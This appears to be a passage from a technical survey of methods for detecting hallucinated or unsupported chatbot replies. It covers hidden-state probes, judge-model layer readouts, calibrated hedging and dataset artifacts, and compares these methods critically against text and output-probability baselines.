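The copy receives the question, the original reply and two control tokens, one that sets the level of confidence and one that tells it to keep the same answer. Including the original reply helped the copy preserve right answers. When it was asked for a confident reply, 88% of the right answers stayed right, compared with 57% for an earlier version that received only the question and the confidence token.

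The share of confident replies that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. Overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, which wasn't a statistically significant change, as expected, because the purpose was to change the wording and not the answers. In one example, BlenderBot described the frogmouth, a bird, as a kind of amphisbaenian that lives in fresh water. The new reply, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish," was still wrong but gave readers some warning.

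Most of the improvement came from the chatbot sounding confident much less often. Of the 3,793 test replies, 1,062 sounded confident before the change and only 72 did afterward. Confident, correct replies fell from about 145 to 28, and the new system hedged about 165 of its 193 right answers. Hedging nearly everything is reasonable for a chatbot this inaccurate, but a more accurate one that hedged six out of seven right answers would annoy users, who might start to ignore the hedges.

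The calibrator helped to choose which replies stayed confident. When the researchers requested hedged wording for every question, 0.7% of the replies still sounded confident, and 22.2% of those were right. That is higher than the original 13.7% but well below the 38.9% reached with the calibrator.

Each test of BlenderBot, a dialogue model, was a single trivia question, so the results don't show how the calibrator would perform in a conversation where a question depends on earlier turns.

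### Unsupported claims in conversations

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) used conversations with several turns from the Conv-FEVER dataset, which supplies the conversation so far and a sentence of knowledge for the next reply. Llama 2 13B wrote that reply. Because this was the base model, without chat training, the researchers put two example conversations in the prompt to show it what to do.

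The researchers count a claim as a hallucination if the sentence supplied to the model doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. In one conversation about bowling, the model was given a sentence stating that three strikes in a row are called a turkey, but it replied that it takes four. They distinguish contradictions like this from claims that the supplied sentence neither supports nor contradicts.

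Three annotators marked the smallest part of each reply that would have to change to make it grounded. In the bowling reply, this is the word "four". A token counted as part of a hallucination if at least two annotators marked it.

Dialogue replies, unlike summaries, contain small talk, so the annotators needed rules for it. If a reply called a turkey "pretty hard" to get and also used the supplied sentence correctly, they ignored the opinion. If the opinion was the entire reply, they marked all of it as a hallucination because it used none of the supplied knowledge. A friendly remark could therefore count as an error even if it wasn't false. This may partly explain why 70% of the 924 dialogue replies contained a hallucination.

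The researchers compared three kinds of probe:

- A linear probe estimates whether a token belongs to a hallucination from that token's hidden state.
- An attention-pooling probe applies learned weighted pooling to all the reply's tokens up to that point.
- An ensemble combines the estimates of separate probes for the attention step and the feed-forward step of every layer, using logistic regression.

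To judge a whole reply, they applied the pooling probe to all of its tokens. They measured the results with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged replies that really contain a hallucination, and recall $R$, the share of replies with hallucinations that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. If 70% of replies contain one, a detector that flags every reply has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.82 even though it can't tell which replies contain hallucinations. The researchers therefore included a detector that flags replies at random, at whatever rate gave the best F1 on validation data. The table compares this random detector with the probes on dialogue and on two other tasks, summarizing news and describing restaurants from lists of attributes.

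| | Dialogue | News summaries | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 924 | 4,684 | 4,998 |
| Share with a hallucination | 70% | 28% | 54% |
| F1, random flags | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| F1, average log-probability of the tokens | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| F1, ChatGPT asked to check the reply | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| F1, pooling probe on the best layer | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
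| F1, pooling ensemble | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| F1, human expert | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The dialogue result is the strongest evidence here that a probe can find ungrounded replies in a conversation. But the F1 of 0.94 makes detection look easier than it was, because random flagging scored 0.79. The test set was also small, with 20% of the replies, or about 185 conversations.

The probe beat the human expert on all three tasks, but this doesn't show a better understanding of the sources. The correct labels were other annotators' majority judgments, and the probe was trained on hundreds or thousands of them. The expert had access to the same training data and some practice with feedback, but may still have disagreed with the majority about borderline cases such as small talk. For news summaries, the expert also had to check every claim against a long article.

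Locating the hallucination within a dialogue reply was much harder. The ensemble scored 0.81 in dialogue on a version of F1 that gives partial credit for overlapping spans, compared with 0.75 for random flags and 0.84 for the expert. On restaurant descriptions, the ensemble scored 0.56 and random flags 0.13. Random flags probably scored so high in dialogue because the marked spans often covered most of the reply, so the dialogue data offers little evidence that a probe can find a single wrong word.

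In a separate experiment, CH-Wang and colleagues ran the same replies through Llama 2 7B and 70B and trained probes on those models' hidden states. They found no significant difference in detection, so the hidden states of the model that wrote the reply weren't essential. This agrees with the results of Rathmayr and colleagues, who used an observer model to check other models' replies. Probes also reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4, which means much of the information they used was available after very little processing.

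The probes' performance depended on the kind of data they were trained on. Because real errors are slow to label, the researchers also made artificial ones by changing the supplied sentence so that an existing reply no longer matched it. A probe trained on artificial dialogue errors reached an F1 of 0.95 on other artificial errors but only 0.83 on real ones, not far above the 0.79 for flagging at random.

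Transfer between tasks was mostly weak too. On dialogue, a probe trained on dialogue had an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for one trained on news summaries and 0.81 for one trained on restaurant descriptions. The dialogue probe scored 0.71 on restaurant descriptions, the same as flagging at random. It transferred much better to news summaries, where it scored 0.67, close to the 0.70 of a probe trained on summaries. The summary probe had the worst result, an F1 of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions.

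An F1 that low probably means the probe flagged almost nothing. F1 requires a fixed threshold, and if all of a probe's scores are lower on a new task, a threshold from the old task will miss most errors even when the ranking is still good. A developer could adjust the threshold with a few labeled examples. AUROC would show whether this was the problem, but the transfer results only include F1.

### Fabricated details in long replies

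A typical chatbot reply is several paragraphs long and mixes true claims with false ones, so a single score for the whole reply isn't very helpful. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each token as the model writes. The probes are meant to detect fabricated entities, including names, dates, places and citations. The researchers count a detail as hallucinated if it is false or a web search can't confirm it, regardless of what any source in the prompt says.

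The researchers asked chat models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, for detailed replies about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and research literature. Most of the prompts encouraged mistakes by asking for as many specific details as possible. Each prompt was a single request and not part of a longer conversation.

Checking thousands of these replies by hand would have been very expensive, so the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet do it with web search. It picked out the entities in each reply, searched for evidence and labeled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

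To test the labels, the researchers had a person check 50 entities, and that person agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of the errors (80.6%) but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

The false alarms could make many of the hallucination labels wrong. If 20 of 100 entities are fabricated, then at these rates Claude would correctly flag about 16 of them and wrongly flag about 13 of the 80 real ones, so around 44% of the hallucination labels would be wrong. The real rates may differ, because Wikipedia passages aren't typical chatbot replies. But a probe trained on such labels could learn to flag obscure facts that are hard to find online, and doing so would raise its score on a test labeled the same way.

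Training a probe on tokens raises another problem, because usually only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be in the last digits, but the label covers the whole phrase. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two kinds of loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\text{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

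The label $y$ is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the probe's estimate for token $i$. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is $-\log p$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0. The first sum covers every token, with tokens inside entities weighted ten times as much as the others. The second sum covers the entities $s$ and uses only the highest token estimate in each.

Suppose a fabricated date has three tokens with estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum gives losses of 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, which pushes the probe to raise its estimates for the harmless tokens too. The second sum gives only 0.11, because one high estimate is enough. For a real date, all three estimates must be low to keep the loss small. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then concentrates on the most informative ones.

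In the tests, each entity's score was the highest score among its tokens. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, had to be adapted for long replies.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical replies (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
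| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Math solutions (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The HealthBench and MATH results are encouraging because the training data contained no prompts from either. The MATH result is also a little surprising, since a solution can be wrong without containing a fabricated entity. The probe may have learned something more general about when the model is wrong.

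The LoRA detector adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers, so unlike a probe on a fixed model, it can change what the chatbot writes. Penalizing changes to the output probabilities reduced this effect. With this penalty, the detector for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact, and a GPT-4.1 judge chose the changed model's replies about as often as the original's.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.87 still makes many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probe catches 65% of the fabricated ones in LongFact. In a reply with 45 real details and 5 fabricated ones, it would catch about three of the fabricated details and wrongly flag four or five real ones. Obeso and colleagues consider their detectors too unreliable for production use.

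In their comparison of long and short replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe trained only on long replies did almost as well on TriviaQA as one trained on TriviaQA itself, with a difference in AUROC of less than 0.05. But a probe trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long replies than one trained on long replies, and training on more trivia questions didn't close the gap. Most studies in this field train probes on short answers, and this result suggests that those probes would do worse on the replies people actually get from chatbots.

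Because the method focuses on entities, it also leaves out some important errors. If a chatbot names a real scientist and a real discovery but wrongly connects the two, neither entity is fabricated. Claude sometimes labeled a longer phrase in such cases, but the method doesn't reliably cover them.

A more flexible probe may do better. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network on the same kind of labels for Qwen 2.5 7B and reported an AUROC of 0.95 on LongFact, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. I treat these figures with caution.

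 For each probe, the reported accuracy is identical to the AUROC to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures.

### Predicting human ratings

A reply can be true and still be rude, irrelevant or much too long. Human ratings cover some of these qualities. Researchers were trying to predict these ratings well before current chatbots existed.

In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues collected 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations. Some came from people and the rest from three dialogue systems of the time. Crowdworkers rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5, with one rating per reply.

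The researchers then trained a model called ADEM to predict the ratings. A separate dialogue model, which hadn't written any of the replies, converts the conversation, the reply and a reference reply written by a person into vectors. ADEM reduces each vector to 50 numbers and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{c^\top M \hat{r} + r^\top N \hat{r} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $c$, $\hat{r}$ and $r$ are the vectors for the conversation, the reply and the reference. Training on the ratings sets the matrices $M$ and $N$, while the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the initial scores on the rating scale. A reply gets a high score if its vector, after being transformed by $M$ and $N$, fits the conversation and resembles the reference.

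On 616 test replies, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference reply, reached only 0.147. Simple similarity computed from the same vectors, without training on the ratings, had a correlation of −0.01, so it didn't predict appropriateness.

In normal use, there is no reference reply to compare a chatbot's reply with. The scores from a version of ADEM that doesn't use a reference had a correlation of 0.363 with the ratings, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings.

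Lowe and colleagues also averaged the scores for each source of replies, and these averages correlated at 0.954 with the average human ratings. But there were only four sources, one of which was people. It's also much easier to recognize that one system is better on average than to judge a single reply.

ADEM did badly on replies from sources it hadn't learned from. When the researchers left one source out of training and tested ADEM on that source's replies, the correlation averaged 0.13, and for one system it was 0.03. A developer who used such a score to evaluate a new chatbot could get nearly useless results.

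Raters tended to prefer shorter replies, probably because short, generic replies suit many conversations, so the researchers had to balance the training data by length. In the more recent Chatbot Arena votes, longer replies had an advantage. A score trained on one group's ratings may therefore reflect a length preference that doesn't hold for another group or another kind of chatbot.

### The intermediate layers of a judge model

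Developers now often ask a language model to rate replies, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge receives the user's request and the finished reply, and outputs a score. Developers can use the judge's hidden states to improve that score. But these hidden states, like an observer model's, can't reveal whether the chatbot was uncertain while writing the reply.

Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, introduced a method of this kind called LAGER. It applies the judge's output layer to the hidden state at every layer, as the logit lens does, and keeps only the logits for the possible scores. It then combines them:

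$$z(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell\, z_\ell(s), \qquad P = \text{softmax}(z), \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_s s\,P(s)$$

The logit for score $s$ at layer $\ell$ is $z_\ell(s)$, and $w_\ell$ is that layer's weight. The weights can all be equal, or the developer can fit them on a small set of human ratings without changing the judge.

The last step calculates an expected score, which preserves information that the judge's written score leaves out. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another reply a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 2. The judge would output 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.2.

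Lai and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings from 1 to 5 in three datasets of replies to instructions. They used the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the scores and the ratings rank the replies. The table shows averages over the three datasets, with and without written reasoning before the score.

| Judge | Most probable score | Expected score, last layer only | All layers, equal weights | All layers, fitted weights |
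|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

Combining the layers with fitted weights gave a higher correlation than the last layer's expected score alone for all six judges, with gains of 0.01 to 0.075. The gain was small for Mistral Small and substantial for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. With equal weights, InternLM3 did worse than with its last layer alone, so a developer should check the method on some human ratings before using it.

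The researchers calculated an expected score from each layer separately in two of the judges. Scores from layers 20 to 30 matched human ratings best, and agreement fell at the last layer. Skean and colleagues found a similar pattern for sentence meaning. Even the best average, 0.57, leaves much of the human ranking unexplained, though people also disagree with each other about ratings.

Smaller language models may also work as judges. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* that the hidden states of small models contain a lot of information about the quality of a text, even when the models are weak at writing.

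The results of the largest study of judges are more mixed. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) had 50 open-weight judges choose the better of two replies and trained probes on the judges' hidden states to predict which reply people had preferred. The judges evaluated each pair in both orders because many are biased toward the first or the second position. The table shows average accuracy on five of the eight datasets, and its second column shows how well reply length alone predicts the human choice.

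| Dataset | Length alone | Judge's verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| PKU-Safe | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

The improvement on LLMBar is large, but the dataset's designers deliberately made the worse reply look better. Always choosing the shorter reply is right 80% of the time, and a probe trained on this dataset can learn that rule. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy was 0.686, compared with 0.507 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The hidden states therefore contained some information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect, but much of the original improvement came from surface features.

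On Arena, the probe was only 1.5 points better than the judge's single verdict, and on HH-RLHF it was 2.7 points worse. Across the eight datasets, the probe's advantage was larger where reply length better predicted the human choice. A developer may gain little from the judge's hidden states if length doesn't predict their users' preferences well.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested two tasks in which the judge scores one reply at a time against a rubric, and found that the hidden states gave no advantage. LAGER improved all six judges in a similar setting. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different datasets and read the hidden states in different ways, but a developer can't assume that LAGER's improvement will carry over to a new rubric.

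The depth at which the judge model forms its decision may partly explain this. When the judge compared two replies, editing its hidden states could change the verdict starting at a median of 58% of the way through the model. When it scored a single reply, the decision formed between 90% and 100% of the way through, so earlier layers may contain less information that the final score misses.

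## What does the score add to the text and the output probabilities?

Much of the advantage of the probes on judge models came from features of the text, such as reply length, that a developer can measure without hidden states. The same may be true of a reliability score. If the text and the output probabilities already predict errors well, a probe can have a high AUROC on its own and still add almost nothing to them.

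### Hidden states contain no extra information

With its weights fixed, a model's hidden states depend only on the tokens it has processed. Anyone with the weights can run a saved prompt and reply through the model a year later and get the same vectors, apart from small rounding differences. Random sampling doesn't change this, because the saved reply shows which token the model drew at each step. The hidden states $h$ are therefore a function of the prompt $x$ and the reply $y$:

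$$h = f_\theta(x, y), \qquad I(c;\, h \mid x, y) = 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for whether the reply is correct. The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much $h$ reduces the uncertainty about $c$ given the prompt $x$ and the reply $y$. It is zero because $x$ and $y$ determine $h$. The output probabilities add no information in this sense either, since the model computes them from the last hidden state.

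Hidden states can still make the information much easier to extract. The number 8,633 is enough to determine whether it is prime, but most people can't tell by looking at it. Telling them that 89 × 97 = 8,633 saves them the work of factoring it. Similarly, a word-count classifier can't recognize "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false unless its training data covered the subject. A dialogue model's weights store facts from an enormous amount of text, and its hidden states may reflect the facts relevant to the reply. A probe can use them after training on only a few thousand labeled replies.

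Recomputing the hidden states requires everything the model processed, including system instructions and any reasoning hidden from the user. The numerical precision also has to match. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally fitted probes at one precision and used them at another, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

The practical value of hidden states depends on how much they improve a detector that already makes good use of the text and output probabilities. They can add little when the text classifier is strong, as in the BlenderBot experiment, where BERT did about as well using only the words.

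### Measuring the gain over a strong baseline

Li and colleagues designed their study around this question. They call the improvement the conditional gain:

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

$S^*$ is a detector that combines many kinds of output-side information, and $S^* + H$ adds hidden states to it. Earlier comparisons often used a much simpler baseline. For example, a study by Orgad and colleagues used a baseline with only the output logits.

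The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model received the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to recall its identifier, such as CWE-79 for cross-site scripting. A reply counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that was neither in the official catalogs nor copied from the prompt. A real identifier for the wrong technique or weakness counted as right, so the task measures fabrication more than correctness. Only 8% of Qwen's replies and 4% of Llama's were wrong by this definition. The second task was a multiple-choice exam, on which each model got about 18% to 19% of the questions wrong.

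The baseline uses five blocks of information:

| Block | Identifier task | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Identifiers in the reply | Chosen letter |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths, words shared with the question |
| Text | Whole reply | Text of the chosen option |
| Generation and sampling | Token probabilities, entropy, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, entropy, agreement between samples |
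| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | Question and all the options |

Putting all of these features into one classifier would let the blocks with thousands of text features swamp the others. The researchers used stacking instead:

1. A separate logistic regression for each block scores the risk that the reply is wrong.
2. Another logistic regression combines the five scores. It learns from scores for replies that the block classifiers weren't fitted on, so it doesn't come to trust a block that has merely memorized its training data.
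3. A second version of the combined detector also receives the score of a linear probe on the hidden states, taken from a layer 70% of the way through the model.

The two combined detectors differ only in that sixth score. The table shows the AUROC on held-out prompts for both detectors and for the probe alone.

| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
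| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

All four gains are positive, but the probe added least on the task where it did best alone. Reported by itself, the Qwen probe's AUROC of 0.94 would look impressive, but the output-side information already contained almost everything useful in the probe's score.

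Part of the explanation is a ceiling effect. Qwen's baseline on identifiers was so close to 1 that even a perfect detector could have gained only 0.0111. One way to allow for this is to measure the relative reduction in misordered pairs, where a detector ranks a wrong reply above a right one. For Qwen, adding hidden states reduced these pairs from 1.11% to 0.95% on identifiers and from 18.0% to 15.1% on multiple choice, or by about 15% in both cases. By this measure, the hidden states were about equally useful on the two tasks, though the interval for the identifier task is wide.

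### Why the identifier baseline was so strong

For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers in each reply reached an AUROC of 0.9826. A reply's label depends entirely on whether its identifiers exist, and the same identifiers appear in replies to many prompts, so a classifier can memorize which ones are fake. Li and colleagues kept all replies to a prompt in the same set, but an identifier could still appear in both the training and test sets.

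They tried to test the detectors on new identifiers but couldn't, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the replies into a single group, leaving no usable split. In a related test, they sorted the identifiers into five sets, tested on one set at a time, and labeled each reply only by its identifiers from that set. The baseline's AUROC fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285. The change in labels makes this a different task, but the result suggests that hidden states may add more when memorized answers are less useful.

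### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

The multiple-choice results show how much the gain depends on what the baseline includes. Without the generation and sampling block, Qwen's baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568, little better than guessing, and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. A researcher who had left out token probabilities and repeated samples could have reported a large benefit, even though the combined detector got worse, dropping from 0.849 to 0.825.

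Llama typically wrote nearly 900 characters of explanation, which the original baseline ignored, while Qwen usually answered with a single letter. When the researchers added the full response to the baseline, Qwen's gain from hidden states barely changed. Llama's baseline rose from 0.7465 to 0.7689, and its gain from hidden states fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387, so about a third of the original gain had come from information already in the visible text.

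A better baseline might reduce the gains further. Li and colleagues represented text by the frequencies of words and short character sequences, which capture meaning poorly, and they didn't include semantic entropy. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the generation and sampling block alone had an AUROC of 0.826, slightly above the full baseline's, so using that block as the baseline reduces the combined detector's advantage from 0.029 to 0.023.

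A better probe could increase the gain, but the alternatives they tried made little difference or did worse. On multiple choice, a neural network with SAPLMA's design gained only 0.0045, which was not clearly different from zero. For identifiers, they wrote a separate statement about whether each one existed and trained the probe on the hidden states for those statements. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the conditional gain rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

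Using a probe can also reduce the number of responses a developer needs to sample. On multiple choice questions, each model's probe alone did at least as well as the full baseline, which required six responses to each question. A developer who can't sample that many could get similar performance from a probe on one response.

The researchers tested two fairly small models on one technical subject, which isn't enough to establish how much hidden states usually add. They fixed the main Qwen analysis in advance, but the Llama results are exploratory. Neither task involved a conversation, where the text of a reply offers more clues than a letter or an identifier does.

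### Datasets that give away the answer

A text baseline also protects against flaws in the test data. If the false answers in a dataset differ in style from the true ones, a probe can detect the style and appear to detect errors. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues that this explains much of the field's apparent progress. It compares 22 detection methods on six datasets, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. In four of the datasets, the model processes prewritten correct and false answers instead of writing its own.

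To test how well wording alone reveals which answers are false, the researchers compared each false answer with the correct one, using a cosine similarity that gives rare words more weight. They report an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote, and 0.69 to 0.89 on the other three datasets. These figures are hard to interpret because the comparison requires the correct answer, which a detector wouldn't have in normal use. As printed, the formula also gives both answers in a pair the same value, so it can't rank one above the other without some further step.

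DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, provides a better demonstration. It averages the hidden states at each of four upper layers and uses the differences between layers as its input. DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own replies to the questions. A developer who relied on the first figure would greatly overestimate how well DRIFT works on the model's own replies.

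Some probes still did well on HaluBench, a dataset that the researchers describe as freely generated replies. DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 there, and each averaged about 0.88 across twelve models. Scores that used only the output did worse:

- 0.54 for agreement between ten samples
- 0.56 for the average log-probability of the reply's tokens
- 0.60 for asking the model whether its answer was true
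- 0.76 for a classifier trained on statistics of the token log-probabilities

The difference of 0.15 between DRIFT and the trained classifier is much larger than the gains that Li and colleagues found. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu didn't add hidden states to a combined output-side detector, so the difference doesn't measure how much hidden states add to such a detector. Wording may also have helped the probes on HaluBench. The text control's AUROC there is 0.77 in the main results table, although it is about 0.50 in a figure in the same paper.

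The paper's most pessimistic claim is about RAGTruth, a dataset of replies based on supplied documents. The researchers say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, and they call it an unsolved problem for detectors that use activations. But their table has scores from 0.39 to 0.78, and Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.879 to 0.894 on the RAGTruth test set.

The amount of training data may explain much of the conflict. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth replies, 400 of them for training, while DRIFT's input had 49,164 numbers per reply. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 replies and still needed to limit the probe's capacity. But HaluBench also had only 500 replies, so sample size can't be the whole explanation.

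Another reason for caution about the exact numbers in *PARALLAX* is that one table gives DRIFT's AUROC on a medical dataset as 0.55 and another gives 0.89. The warning about ready-made answers is still sound, and the drop on HaluEval supports it, but the paper doesn't show that hidden states are useless for detecting ungrounded replies.

### Hidden states from a different model

The recomputation argument applies directly to the observer method of Rathmayr and colleagues. The observer model did not generate the reply, so its hidden states are computed only from the text and its own weights. If these states help detect unsupported claims, it is because they make information in the text easier to extract.

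The researchers compared the probe with asking the observer directly. They gave each of four models the source, question and reply, asked whether any part of the reply was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728 across the models, and for each model it was at least 0.166 lower than the probe's. Both methods need a single pass through the model.

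The hidden states may not be the only reason for the difference. The probe was trained on thousands of labeled replies, while the question included no examples and the researchers tried only one wording. A fairer comparison is with LettuceDetect, a text classifier that two of the researchers, Kovács and Recski, had already trained on the same dataset to mark unsupported passages. Its larger version had an AUROC of 0.864, only 0.030 below the best probe.

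A weighted average of LettuceDetect's score and the best probe's score had an AUROC of 0.924, higher than either score alone. Adding the hidden-state probe to LettuceDetect, a strong text-based detector, therefore raised the AUROC by 0.060, with a 95% interval of 0.050 to 0.070. This resembles a conditional gain, but the baseline contained no token probabilities or repeated samples. The observer also had 14 billion parameters, compared with about 400 million for LettuceDetect, and a larger text classifier might have narrowed the gap. An observer with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC almost as much, to 0.915.

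Some of the probe's performance came from differences between the models that wrote the replies. GPT-4's replies contained unsupported content 9.3% of the time and Mistral 7B's 55.8% of the time, so a probe that detects Mistral's style can rank many replies correctly without using the source. The best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.857 when the researchers calculated it separately for each of the six models and averaged the results. Comparing only replies of similar length had a smaller effect, reducing the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881.

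The method was weaker on dialogue. The researchers trained their probes on RAGTruth, which has no conversations, and applied them to HaluEval without further training. The AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.682 to 0.804 on conversations. Even these scores could be too high if some of HaluEval's differences in wording resemble those the probes learned from RAGTruth.

### Recall and truth

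If hidden states do help, this may be because the model represents whether a claim is true, or because its hidden states differ depending on whether it is recalling something about the subject or guessing. Recall and truth often go together, but the distinction matters because a model can also recall a misleading association.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the signal mostly reflects recall. They illustrate this with two wrong answers about birthplaces. A model that has learned almost nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. If it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it's drawing on a strong link between Obama and the city where he built his career. The same link would produce correct answers to other questions about him.

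The researchers call the Chicago error an associated hallucination and the Portland error an unassociated one. To separate the two types in practice, they tested how much each answer depended on the person's name:

1. The model completes a prompt such as "The name of the father of [person] is", and the researchers compare its answer with the one in Wikidata, a public database.
2. They block attention to the tokens of the person's name and calculate the output probabilities again.
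3. They measure how far the probabilities moved. If a wrong answer's probabilities moved further than the average for correct answers, they count it as associated. Otherwise it is unassociated.

They measure the movement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$ with their average $m$:

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

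$D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose only Chicago and Portland are possible answers. If blocking the name changes their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.28 bits. If they change only from 55% and 45% to 45% and 55%, it's 0.007 bits.

The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so the unassociated group probably includes some errors in which the model used what it had learned about the person.

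The experiments used 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The counts for Mistral 7B were similar. Both were base models completing sentences rather than chatbots answering users.

The researchers then trained probes to separate correct answers from one type of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 for testing. The table shows the AUROC for Llama, along with three scores computed without hidden states.

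| Score | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person (Wikipedia page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every score worked much better on the unassociated errors. For Mistral, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. The answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.46 on Mistral's associated errors, slightly worse than guessing, so the model tended to give those wrong answers a higher probability than its correct ones.

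A test that mixes the two types of error can hide this weakness. The probability score needs no training, so its AUROC over all of Llama's errors is the average of 0.49 and 0.86, weighted by how common each type was. The result is about 0.80, which looks good even though the score can't detect associated errors at all.

The hidden states show a similar pattern. By layer 25 of Llama's 32 layers, the last-token hidden states for different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, because each contained information about a different person. The hidden states for associated hallucinations also averaged about 0.2 and overlapped heavily with those for correct answers. Those for unassociated hallucinations averaged about 0.5, because little information about the person had reached the last token and they mostly reflected the wording that the prompts shared.

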